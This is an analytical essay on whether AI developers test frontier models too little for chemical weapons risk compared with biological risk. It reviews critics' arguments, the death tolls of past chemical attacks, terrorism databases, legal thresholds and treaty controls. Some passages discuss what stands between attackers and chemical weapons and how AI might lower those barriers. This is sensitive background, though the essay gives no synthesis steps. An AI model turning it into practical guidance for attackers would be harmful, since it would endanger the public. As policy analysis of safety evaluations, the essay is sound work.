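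A made-up example shows how this could work for AI testing. Suppose that missing a dangerous ability carries 1,000 units of risk in biology and 1 unit in chemistry, after allowing for how likely each kind of attack is. Suppose also that every test costs the same and halves the remaining risk in its field. The first biological test removes 500 units, the second removes 250, and the tenth removes slightly less than 1. An eleventh would remove about 0.49 units, while the first chemical test would remove 0.5, so the chemical test should come next.

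On these assumptions, it would have been sensible for Anthropic to run ten biological tests and no chemical ones on Claude Opus 4, but an eleventh test should have been chemical. If the biological risk were only 100 times as large as the chemical risk, the first chemical test should come after seven biological ones.

The assumption that each test halves the remaining risk matters a great deal. If each test removed only a tenth of it, the first 66 tests should all be biological. Someone who favours biology could point out that the ten tests on Opus 4 didn't settle whether it could help amateurs, so more biological testing would still have been useful. A first chemical test might also cost more than another biological one, because the developer would have to find new experts and write new material.

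However, repeated biological tests often cover much of the same ground. All four tests that OpenAI used on Astra for the High threshold covered laboratory skills and troubleshooting, and models may already have reached the ceiling on two of them. If so, OpenAI would learn very little from running those two on the next model. A first chemical test would probably be at least as useful as rerunning one of them, although a better biological test might be more useful than either.

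OpenAI's own categories make the lack of chemical tests harder to justify. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations". That fits its biological testing, but OpenAI lists no chemical evaluations for Astra. It puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower tier, called research categories, for risks that don't yet meet all five criteria for tracking. For these risks, OpenAI commits to studying the threats and investing in rigorous evaluations. If it moved chemistry from the tracked categories to this tier, chemistry would formally rank lower, but OpenAI would be more clearly committed to building tests for it.

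## The case that chemistry is neglected

Someone can believe that a pandemic would be far worse than any chemical attack and still think developers test too little for chemical weapons risk. Critics have given four main reasons. Making a chemical weapon may take abilities that biological tests don't measure. Smaller attacks are more likely than pandemics, and could give warning of something worse. AI may be weakening the barriers that have made chemical weapons hard to get. And nobody seems to test whether models can help investigators find a secret weapons programme.

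These reasons all support more chemical testing, but they rest on different assumptions. Only some of them assume that chemical weapons can do a lot of harm.

### Abilities that belong to chemistry

A chemist who has worked on language models and evaluations made the first argument in detail in a 2026 online post. Whenever the chemist expressed interest in chemical evaluations, people assumed the chemist meant biological ones. The chemist finds "chem-bio" a useful label, but thinks it goes with an unspoken belief that work on biology automatically covers chemistry.

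Experiments in both biology and chemistry depend on tacit knowledge, such as a sense that a mixture doesn't look right, and on images and instrument readings that a text-only quiz leaves out. A developer could use much the same test design in either field to check whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. The content of the tests is harder to share, because chemical work goes wrong in different ways from biological work.

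Chemicals, unlike pathogens, don't reproduce, so a chemist who wants more of a substance has to make more of it. A process that works for a small batch may fail at a larger scale, for example because heat moves through a large batch differently. Questions about small batches therefore wouldn't show whether a model could help with large-scale production.

The chemist also wants tests to measure what a model enables someone to do, rather than what it can recall about listed substances. If a developer asked a model about 500 dangerous chemicals, a high score would show that it can identify them as toxic, which a reference book also does, but much less about whether it could help someone plan the work or recover from a failed step. The danger also depends on the amount and setting, since a chemical that is manageable in one case can be very harmful in another.

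Grok 4 Fast's score of 77.5% on WMDP's chemistry questions shows why neglecting chemistry matters. Experts scored 43.3%, according to the newsletter essay *Mind the Chemical Gap*, which takes the figure from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. If the two scores are comparable, the model easily beat the experts on these questions, though that doesn't mean it could do a chemist's job.

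Lists can also miss new threats, as Pannu and colleagues warn about biology. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC, share this concern. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

The same chemical knowledge can lead to a new medicine, a factory accident or a deliberate poisoning. Chemists therefore distinguish safety (preventing accidents) from security (preventing misuse). A model could give excellent advice on avoiding accidents and still help someone who wanted to cause harm, so a good result on a safety test would be weak evidence that the model resists misuse.

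Finally, the chemist worries that if most test designers come from biology, they may fill their datasets with pathogens and concentrate on how diseases spread, without noticing what they have left out. The chemist doesn't count how many evaluators come from each field.

The chemist had just finished a doctorate that combined laboratory experiments with computational work, but had been reading about chemical security for only a couple of months. The post gives good reasons to expect biological tests to miss some chemical abilities, but it contains no test results and no example of a model that looked safe in biology and turned out to be dangerous in chemistry.

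### Smaller attacks and early warnings

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that too much attention goes to one scenario, a lone terrorist using AI to make a pandemic virus. They want developers and governments to look harder at terrorist groups and states, and at chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people. On this view, an anthrax attack could be as neglected as a chemical one, and the gap in attention would be between pandemics and all other threats rather than between biology and chemistry.

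Like the chemist, Hersman and Nelson think that different weapons need different tests because the technical steps differ. Their more distinctive argument is that the smaller attacks are more likely than a pandemic and could still kill many people and devastate communities. They give no figures for how often such attacks happen or how much AI might increase their frequency, so their essay doesn't establish how much testing the smaller attacks deserve.

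Hersman and Nelson also argue that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with an AI model today may be rehearsing for a biological attack later. A company that watches only for signs of a pandemic could miss that person until the more dangerous stage. This is plausible, but they don't describe anyone who moved from one kind of weapon to the other. It would help to know how often people make that move, and how often those who fail with one weapon give up.

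The early-warning argument also supports monitoring users more than running capability evaluations. A company can notice that someone keeps asking about chemical attacks without knowing how much its model would help them. Evaluations could still help it decide which conversations to take most seriously. The OPCW's advisers recommend a list of signs that would help national authorities recognize when someone is misusing AI, such as unusual patterns of queries to chemistry software. This is closer to monitoring than to evaluation.

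In a February 2026 opinion piece in TIME, Hersman and Nelson complained that some companies publish tests on pandemics without explaining whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. Anthropic has since added some chemical testing, but the complaint still applies to OpenAI.

Chemical attacks could also become more likely. An August 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that AI is eroding barriers that chemical security has relied on. The OPCW's advisers similarly worry that people could misuse AI tools to design or modify toxic chemicals with less expertise and in less time, although they note that the most automated laboratories are still found mainly in advanced research.

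### Tests for defenders

Existing chemical benchmarks measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to help with it. *Mind the Chemical Gap* criticises the lack of tests for whether a model can help an analyst discover that someone has a chemical weapons programme.

Such an analyst might have customs records, satellite images, company filings and social media posts. Most would be irrelevant, and some might be deliberately misleading. The analyst has to judge whether the rest indicates a weapons programme or an ordinary factory. A model with an excellent knowledge of chemistry could be bad at this, by overlooking important evidence or raising too many false alarms.

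The author offers two explanations for why nobody has built a test like this. Confirmed chemical weapons cases are rare and politically sensitive, which makes it hard to collect examples with known answers. AI safety researchers have also focused mainly on uplift to attackers, and much less on help for defenders. But the second explanation applies equally to biology, and the essay doesn't mention any such biological test. If there isn't one, developers are neglecting defence in both fields, and the lack of a chemical test has little to do with chemistry.

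The OPCW does have work that AI could help with. About 90 governments send it declarations, from half a page to more than 2,000 pages long, about their chemical facilities and activities. Nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, sometimes handwriting, so staff have to enter the information manually. The OPCW's advisers want an AI system that would make these records searchable. Staff could then find discrepancies more easily, such as one country declaring exports of a controlled chemical that its trading partner never declared as imports.

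A system that missed these discrepancies, or invented them, could seriously damage an inspection regime that depends on governments' trust. *Mind the Chemical Gap* warns that organizations might start relying on such tools before anyone has measured how well they work. The advisers seem to have considered this, as they propose a small pilot with human reviewers, checks against data with known answers, and an error rate above which staff would review the system.

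They also recommend validating AI models that identify substances from sensor readings and laboratory measurements. Many chemists use "detection" to mean identifying a substance in a sample, and researchers already test specialized AI systems on this task. The claim that detection goes untested is therefore too broad, though it may well be true of general-purpose models that search public information for hidden weapons programmes.

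The essay's author reports high confidence that chemical risk is measured too little, moderate confidence that a detection test is the right remedy, and low-to-moderate confidence that the test would help defenders in practice.

### What the OPCW's advisers wrote about proxies

The author's high confidence rests partly on a March 2026 OPCW report. *Mind the Chemical Gap* says the report contains the first treaty-level acknowledgement that using biology as a proxy for chemistry has drawbacks. If this were right, it would be the most authoritative support for any of the four arguments, since the others come largely from essays and an online post.

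However, the OPCW's advisers never write in their report that developers use biological tests to judge chemical risk, or that chemical risks get too little testing as a result.

The essay supports its claim by quoting what it calls independent commentary on the report. But its source list dates that commentary to November 2025, four months before the OPCW published the report, so the commentary can't have been describing the published report. Its point about biological proxies may still be reasonable.

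The OPCW's working group, which had 15 members from 14 countries, spent 2025 studying how AI could affect the CWC. The OPCW asked it to cover subjects such as chemical production, automated laboratories, data and training, and to consider which existing safeguards could prevent misuse. The OPCW did not ask it to examine how AI companies divide their testing between biology and chemistry.

In one of the two passages that come closest to the essay's claim, the advisers describe the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They note the group's concern that general-purpose models could make chemical weapons easier to design, but don't criticize how its members test for this risk.

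In the other passage, the advisers discuss a proposal to check biological design software for dangerous abilities before release, and suggest that companies selling software for planning chemical production might do something similar. Those companies would be adapting a method from biology to test chemistry directly, whereas a developer that uses biology as a proxy relies on the biological result and skips the chemical test. The suggestion therefore fits well with the case for separate chemical tests, but the advisers don't present it as a criticism of what developers do now.

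The OPCW's report is good evidence that specialists in chemical weapons take the misuse of AI seriously, but not that they think developers neglect chemistry in favour of biology. It is also advice from scientists, not a position adopted by the treaty's member governments. The claim that chemistry gets less testing doesn't depend on the report, because the developers' own publications show it.

### Which arguments need chemical harm to be large

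One commenter on the chemist's post objected that a biological attack could cause a pandemic with an extremely high death rate, and knew of no way to do comparable harm with chemicals. Chemistry therefore seemed a lower priority to the commenter, who acknowledged that they might not know enough about it.

The chemist called this a fair point and did not claim that chemical weapons could match a pandemic, but argued that chemistry involves its own abilities and ways of failing, which developers should understand even if the worst case is smaller. The chemist added that some substances not normally considered weapons could have much more serious consequences if produced on a larger scale.

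That last point is less persuasive, because having to make a much larger quantity is also an obstacle for an attacker. But the main reply works, because it requires only that chemical harm be large enough to deserve a test. OpenAI has accepted this by tracking chemical weapons as a possible cause of severe harm. It could still answer that a chemical test wouldn't change its decisions, but that is a different defence from saying the harm is too small.

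Another commenter thought of chemical weapons mainly as a means of targeted killing. The commenter believed that bad ideas and practical laboratory problems had made even dedicated chemical terrorists quite ineffective, and that AI could help them overcome both. Chemical attacks would then be more worrying, though still not comparable to a pandemic.

The other arguments depend on the size of the harm in different ways:

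| Argument | Does chemical harm have to be large? | What else has to be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry needs its own tests | No, but it has to be large enough to be worth tracking | Biological tests miss important chemical abilities |
| Smaller attacks deserve more attention | Yes in total, though each attack can be small | Smaller attacks are much more frequent than pandemics |
| Smaller attacks give warning of larger ones | No | Some people who explore chemical attacks go on to attempt biological ones |
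| AI is weakening the barriers | Yes, or weaker barriers wouldn't matter much | The barriers have been important, and AI makes them easier to overcome |
| Defenders need tests too | Only the harm from weapons programmes matters here, not the harm from people misusing a model | Analysts would use general-purpose models to look for these programmes |

The argument that chemical weapons deserve more testing because chemical attacks would happen more often needs the most evidence. An attack that kills 20 people would have to happen 50,000 times as often as a pandemic that kills a million to cause the same number of deaths. A developer that ranks risks by expected deaths would therefore need very strong evidence about frequency before it ranked chemical risk above biological risk, though someone could reasonably also count the fear and disruption that repeated attacks cause.

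The same developer couldn't dismiss the early-warning argument this way. If chemical attacks do give warning of biological ones, that warning is more valuable the worse a pandemic would be.

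## How much harm chemical weapons do, and how often they are used

Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1980, while there have been at most a few dozen confirmed deaths from biological attacks. OpenAI's claim that biology has the higher *potential* severity therefore rests on natural epidemics, such as the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions, and on estimates of what a biological weapon could do if used effectively, rather than on past attacks.

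### The deadliest chemical attacks

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi government forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people and injuring another 7,000 to 10,000. Iraq was then at war with Iran, and its chemical weapons killed or injured about 50,000 Iranians during that war, according to *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of the US Congress.

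The death toll is even less certain for the attack on Ghouta, an area outside Damascus where Syrian government forces used a nerve agent on 21 August 2013. Estimates run from 281 to 1,729. The government was besieging the area, which made it hard to count the dead. Even the highest estimate is well below the lowest for Halabja. In 2017, an attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun killed at least 89 people and injured more than 500, according to the opposition's health authority.

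All these attackers were governments whose weapons programmes already employed chemists, so a chatbot that helps beginners would have made little difference to them. Aum Shinrikyo better illustrates what developers worry about. This Japanese religious cult made a nerve agent itself and used it on the public twice. Its attack on the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 injured hundreds of people and killed eight, one of whom died years later. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13, or 14 counting a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. More than 5,000 people went to hospital after the subway attack, though many had mild symptoms or none.

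Aum had money, trained scientists and several years to prepare, but its technical efforts fell well short of its plans, and it killed far fewer people than it wanted to. It also tried to use biological weapons, and as far as anyone knows those attempts killed nobody. One group is a very small sample, but this is the closest thing to a direct comparison that exists, because the same people tried both kinds of weapon and only the chemical one worked.

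### Estimates of what each weapon could do

The Office of Technology Assessment also estimated how many unprotected people would die if an attacker used each kind of weapon efficiently on a city. In round numbers, a single nerve agent attack would kill hundreds, an atomic bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would kill tens of thousands, and an anthrax attack would kill hundreds of thousands or more, about as many as a hydrogen bomb. In the best weather for the attacker, the nerve agent would kill thousands and the anthrax would kill millions. Anthrax was hundreds of times deadlier than the nerve agent in each kind of weather.

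This difference comes from potency, because a tiny amount of anthrax bacteria is enough to cause disease. Contagion doesn't explain it, since anthrax hardly ever spreads between people. The difference complicates Hersman and Nelson's argument, which groups anthrax with chemical weapons as a neglected threat smaller than a pandemic. The two may be equally neglected, but on these estimates anthrax is far more dangerous.

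The office described the assumptions behind its estimates as "somewhat arbitrary". Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reprints one set of the estimates without that warning. Each estimate covers one delivery by one attacker, so it isn't an upper limit. The attack on Halabja killed many more people than the office estimated for a nerve agent attack in similar weather, because Iraq could attack on a larger scale.

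Nobody has tested the anthrax estimate in a real attack. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The amount was probably small, so the accident neither refutes nor confirms the estimate. The comparison applies mainly to competent attackers, and much less to beginners, who might fail with either weapon.

In 1993, the office doubted whether chemical weapons should count as weapons of mass destruction at all, and thought that in some battles they might do no more damage than the same weight of ordinary explosives. It also thought they were considerably more likely to be used than biological or nuclear weapons. The present disagreement involves the same two considerations, severity on one side and frequency of use on the other.

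### Bhopal

The worst chemical disaster of the past half-century was a factory leak rather than an attack. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and drifted over nearby neighbourhoods. The first official count was about 2,300 deaths, and the state government later put the number at nearly 3,800. Other estimates, which include people who died of their injuries over the following years, exceed 15,000. The leak also injured hundreds of thousands of people.

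Even the lowest of these figures is higher than the highest estimate for Ghouta and is more than 100 times the number of people Aum killed in its two nerve agent attacks. Most accounts blame bad maintenance and failed safety systems, though the company that owned the factory blamed sabotage by a worker.

Bhopal gives some support to the chemist in the previous section who argued that ordinary substances can do great harm in large enough amounts. A factory already holds such amounts, while a person starting from nothing would have to get them, which makes mass poisoning hard. An evaluation that only tested whether a model could help someone make a recognized chemical weapon would miss this kind of disaster. But Bhopal also shows roughly how much harm the worst chemical releases do. It killed thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people in a crowded city at night, but the harm did not keep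 spreading as a disease can. A severe pandemic could kill a thousand times as many.

### How often groups and individuals try

The most useful source on how often people outside governments attempt chemical attacks is a database at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It has 593 events from 1990 to 2024, according to *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025). It covers plots as well as attacks, and mostly leaves out crimes with no ideological motive. An earlier START database, described in *Pick Your POICN*, had 517 events from 1990 to 2017.

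The table converts Binder's percentages into approximate numbers of cases. Some plotters explored both kinds of weapon, so a few events appear in both columns.

| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| All events, including plots | about 456 | about 132 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | about 237 | 28 |
| Attacks and attempts as a share of events | about 52% | about 21% |

Chemical agents are more common than biological ones at every stage of a plot, and the difference grows as plots advance. About half of the chemical events reached at least an attempt, compared with about a fifth of the biological ones. That could mean chemical attacks are easier to carry out. It could also mean that police take biological plots more seriously and stop them sooner, or that more people talk about biological weapons without doing anything.

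The biological column also looks more alarming than it should. About half of the biological events involved toxins, such as ricin, which can't multiply or spread. The database records no attack or attempted attack with a biological agent other than a toxin since 2011. Binder concludes that sophisticated biological efforts are extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 fit that description, since the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them.

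Most attacks killed nobody. Of the 284 attacks and attempts with any kind of agent, 65 caused at least one known death from the agent. (Binder gives this as 31.3%, but 65 out of 284 is 23%.) For another 28, public information was too poor to say how many people the agent killed. Over 35 years, the agents caused 546 known deaths, or about 16 a year worldwide, and at least 5,845 injuries. Chemical agents caused almost all the deaths in the database's records up to 2020.

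Sixteen deaths a year is low for terrorism, and the trend has been downward since about 2000. The last year with more than ten events of any kind was 2017. But the attacks have come in surges, the first by Aum in the early 1990s, another by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and a third by Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. At least 43% of attacks took place around an active insurgency, and every recorded attack since 2021 has been in Ukraine or Russia. Because a few organized groups account for much of the record, a low number of attacks in one decade doesn't guarantee a low number in the next.

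Ordinary criminals add to the total. START's new database of criminal cases is still small, but its 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Of the 48 attacks and attempts among them, 39 used a chemical and 9 used a biological agent, and every biological case involved a toxin. Many of the attackers poisoned members of the public to hurt an employer or a business rival. In a separate database of individuals that goes back to 1932, Binder found 12 people who had each used chemical or biological agents to kill at least five others. Together they killed 203 people, and all had criminal rather than ideological motives. Developers who think only about terrorists could overlook such criminals, though few of these criminals' attacks would come near OpenAI's threshold of thousands of victims.

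Binder's data slightly support Hersman and Nelson's suggestion that interest in a chemical attack can be an early warning of a biological one. In 51 of START's events, the plotters explored both chemical and biological agents, though the data don't show which came first. Binder also looked at 32 abandoned plots and confirmed that 12 of them led to a later plot with conventional weapons, such as a bomb. A developer that noticed a chemical plot early might therefore prevent a bombing, which is a good reason to monitor for chemical misuse even if the person never explores biological weapons.

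All these counts come from public sources, which have gaps. The United States accounts for 21% of events, probably in part because its courts and newspapers publish more than those of many other countries. Governments may have stopped plots without announcing them. The database could also miss poisonings that doctors mistook for something else. This problem seems worse for biological attacks, because a small deliberate outbreak can look like a natural one.

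### Recent use by governments

The OPCW has continued to find evidence of chemical weapons use. In January 2023 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out a 2018 chemical attack on the town of Douma that killed 43 people. In February 2024 they concluded that Islamic State had used a blister agent in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. Since November 2024 the OPCW has reported finding a riot-control agent in samples from the front line in Ukraine. The treaty lets police use such agents but bans their use in war. The OPCW didn't determine who had used the agent.

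Laboratories working for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed the nerve agents used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Both men survived, but the agent used against Skripal later killed a woman who had no connection to him.

No comparable list exists for biological weapons. The last large-scale use that historians have established was by Japan in China, before and during the Second World War. The Office of Technology Assessment put the deaths in the hundreds, while some later historians put them in the hundreds of thousands. If the later estimates are right, these attacks killed more people than Halabja, Ghouta and Bhopal combined, although an army carried them out over several years.

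The critics are right that people use chemical weapons much more often than biological ones, and the attacks continue. We can't calculate whether that makes up for the difference in severity, because one of the numbers we would need is missing.

### Weighing frequent attacks against a rare pandemic

A simple way to combine frequency with severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected number of deaths per year. The following numbers are invented:

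- A chemical attack that kills 100 people has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year.
- A deliberate pandemic that kills 10 million people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any given year. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year.

On these numbers, the pandemic is ten times as great a risk as the chemical attack, even though it would happen only once in 100,000 years on average. If its annual probability were 1 in a million, the two risks would be equal, and if it were 1 in 10 million, the chemical attack would be ten times as great a risk.

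Historical data can at least show whether an estimate for chemical attacks is wildly wrong. The estimate of ten deaths a year is close to the 16 a year in START's database. Including attacks by governments would raise the figure considerably. The attacks on Halabja and Ghouta alone average between 90 and 180 deaths a year from 1988 to 2024, although starting the count in the year of Halabja makes this average look high.

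Nobody can check the pandemic estimate this way. START's database covers 35 years and contains no deliberate pandemic. The chance of seeing none in that time would be 99.97% if the true probability were 1 in 100,000 a year, and 99.997% if it were 1 in a million. Even at 1 in 1,000, which would make the expected harm 10,000 deaths a year, the chance would be 97%. The absence of a pandemic attack is likely in all three cases, so it doesn't help to choose between them. It is evidence only against very high probabilities, such as 9% a year, which would give about a 4% chance of 35 years without one.

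A longer record wouldn't help much, because the probability of an attack has presumably changed. People in 1950 couldn't order genetic material or ask an AI model for advice, so earlier decades without an attack are weak evidence about the risk now.

Analysts can instead break an attack into steps and estimate the chance of success at each one. Suppose an attack takes five steps, each with a 10% chance of success, and one person a year tries it. The chance of a successful attack is then 1 in 100,000 a year. If the chance at each step is 6.3%, the result is about 1 in a million, and the expected harm from the pandemic falls from ten times that of the chemical attack to the same level. Two careful experts could easily disagree about whether a step has a 10% or a 6% chance of success, and no experiment could ethically settle it. The steps also aren't independent, since someone skilled enough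 to manage the first is more likely to manage the rest.

So the ranking depends on a number that people have to judge rather than measure, though some judgements are better than others. The worst pandemics might kill far more than 10 million people. If the pandemic in the example killed a billion, it would match the chemical attack at a probability of 1 in 100 million, and very few people would confidently say the risk is lower than that. This seems to me the strongest reason to keep biology first, because with a death toll that high, the ranking can hold even if the estimated likelihood is much too high.

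Developers, though, are trying to measure how much a model *adds* to each risk, and the larger risk isn't necessarily the one a model increases most. If a model made both events in the example 10% more likely, it would add 1 expected death a year from the chemical attack and 10 from the pandemic. But suppose it doubled the chance of the chemical attack and left the chance of the pandemic unchanged, because the remaining laboratory work was still too hard for the people it helped. It would then add 10 expected deaths a year from the chemical attack and none from the pandemic. A developer needs some measure of uplift in both fields to tell which of these cases it is in.

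### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Lawmakers have avoided this problem by setting one threshold of harm for every kind of weapon. California's Senate Bill 53 covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do this is by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

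New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The original bill covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended law, which New York will enforce from January 2027, uses California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess whether their models could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by making such weapons much easier to get. Each company then defines its own levels of acceptable risk, as the code doesn't set a number of deaths.

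The American thresholds are far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The table compares past chemical attacks with all of these thresholds, but only by number of victims, because none of the attacks involved AI.

| Attack | Deaths | More than 50 dead or seriously injured (California and New York) | Thousands dead or gravely injured (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1995 | 13 or 14 | Probably, counting serious injuries | Probably not, since most injuries were mild |
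| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | At least 89 | Yes | No |
| Ghouta, 2013 | 281 to 1,729 | Yes | Possibly, depending on the injuries |
| Halabja, 1988 | 3,200 to 5,000 | Yes | Yes |

An attack the size of Khan Shaykhun, or the hypothetical attack that kills 100 people, would be a catastrophe under both state laws but fall below OpenAI's own threshold. OpenAI still has to consider attacks of this size under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the lower threshold.

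The laws don't cover every case in which a model helps a poisoner. California's law excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, unless the other source is also an AI model. So a model that repeated a textbook would not create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, but one that worked out why a particular person's attempt had failed might, because no textbook contains that answer. This distinction is close to the idea of uplift. A quiz on published chemical facts would therefore be a poor test of whether a model poses the kind of risk the law describes.

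Neither state requires a separate chemical test. Large developers can choose how they assess catastrophic risks, provided they publish the method and follow it. A company could presumably comply by publishing that it judges chemical risk from biological results, as OpenAI does, and then doing so. California's legislators seem to have been thinking mainly of biology. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes chemical weapons, but the law's opening findings, which list the dangers that worried them, mention biological attacks and not chemical ones.

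## What stands between a person and a chemical weapon

Making a chemical weapon takes ingredients, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments have spent decades making the ingredients harder to get. If those efforts work, even a model with excellent knowledge of chemistry may give an attacker little help, and developers would have a good reason to test chemistry less than biology. OpenAI doesn't make this argument. Anthropic makes only half of it, because it says that biological weapons are getting easier to make but doesn't say whether chemical weapons are too.

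### A ban on purposes, backed by lists

The CWC defines a chemical weapon mainly by what its owner intends to do with it. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A pesticide company can therefore own a tank of a poisonous chemical, but a person who keeps the same chemical to poison commuters has a chemical weapon, even if no government has ever listed it.

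Inspectors can't check what someone intends to do with a chemical, so the treaty also sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use that armies developed or used mainly as weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for students in simulated UN meetings. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, usually in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that could be used as weapons or to make them. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 and loosest for Schedule 3.

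Governments must tell the OPCW about relevant chemicals and factories on their territory. A new member has 30 days to send its first declaration, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide by NACWC, the authority that carries out the treaty in India. OPCW inspectors then visit declared sites to check that the declarations are true. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, though no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A network of independent laboratories analyses any samples the inspectors take away, and each laboratory must keep passing proficiency tests to stay in the network.

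The treaty also restricts trade. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and only for a few purposes such as medical research. They may not send Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, and they need a written assurance about the final use before sending Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined, so most of the world's trade in these chemicals takes place between members.

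A treaty binds governments, so members have to pass criminal laws that apply the ban to individuals and companies, according to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide by VERTIC, a nonprofit that helps governments write such laws. According to the guide, members also have to make sure that people under their jurisdiction make, trade and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. The laws should also cover members' citizens abroad. For someone acting alone, the national law matters much more than the inspections, which mostly take place at factories.

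The export controls agreed by the Australia Group are another barrier. Governments set up this informal group in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, having bought some of the ingredients and equipment from foreign companies. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, agree on common lists of goods that need an export licence, including ingredients for chemical weapons and the equipment to make them. The arrangement is not legally binding, so each member has to apply the lists through its own laws.

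The *Modern Diplomacy* opinion piece *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* says international controls on ingredients have created an effective barrier against terrorists and other non-state groups. It gives no figures, which would be hard to collect because someone who gives up when a supplier refuses their first order leaves little trace.

### Biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no inspection system to check compliance. Governments negotiated over one in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

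| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| How the treaty defines the ban | By purpose | By purpose |
| Lists of materials | Three schedules in the treaty, plus the Australia Group's lists | None in the treaty, but the Australia Group lists pathogens, toxins and equipment |
| Reports by governments | Compulsory declarations | A yearly exchange of information that many governments skip |
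| Inspections | Routine visits, and challenge inspections on request | None |
| Staff | An organization with several hundred employees | A support unit with a handful |

Inspections would be harder to design for biology than for chemistry, even if every government wanted them. If a factory takes in 100 tonnes of a controlled chemical and its products account for only 90, an inspector can ask what happened to the other ten. This check works because chemicals don't multiply. Disease-causing organisms do, much as a baker can grow a spoonful of sourdough starter into enough for a whole bakery, so an inspector learns very little from weighing what a laboratory holds.

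A chemical attacker who wants to do more harm therefore has to buy more ingredients, and each purchase is another chance for a supplier to become suspicious. A biological attacker mainly needs one sample of the right organism, so governments and companies concentrate on that first step, for example by licensing the laboratories that hold dangerous organisms and by screening orders for genetic material. The first step can be very hard, but once someone gets past it, controls on materials are much less useful.

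These barriers give developers some reason to test for biological weapons risk first. Controls on materials do more to prevent chemical weapons than biological weapons, so preventing chemical weapons depends less on people lacking the information to make them.

### The argument from old knowledge

A second argument that models add little to chemical risk is that they repeat what is already published. Chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, armies studied them for decades afterwards, and much of the science has been in print for a long time.

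People have mostly made this argument about biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence on the models then available to the public and concluded that their information didn't meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack beyond what the internet already did. It cited a US government commission that had reached a similar view in January 2024, and added that causing harm takes physical work as well as information. If anything, the argument should be stronger for chemistry, because the best-known weapons are older and making them doesn't involve keeping anything alive.

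The evidence behind this claim is now outdated, though. Within months, Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 found that people with the model wrote much better plans for a biological weapon than people with only the internet. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, had already found growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to both chemical and biological weapons, for experts as well as novices. It also noted that much of the key evidence on biological weapons, including what usually stops attackers, is confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to check either side's claims.

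The argument is also flawed because having information isn't the same as being able to use it. Students can find the answers to most homework problems in a library, but they still pay tutors to work out where they went wrong. A model can likewise work out where a chemist went wrong.

Researchers at a drug company showed in 2022 that AI software for finding new medicines could also propose more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, some of them apparently new. These were computer predictions, and the researchers didn't make any of the molecules. Anyone trying to make them would face the same obstacles as before, and a terrorist has little need for a new poison when known ones are deadly enough. The result matters more for the risk from governments and well-funded groups, which the higher thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic are meant to cover.

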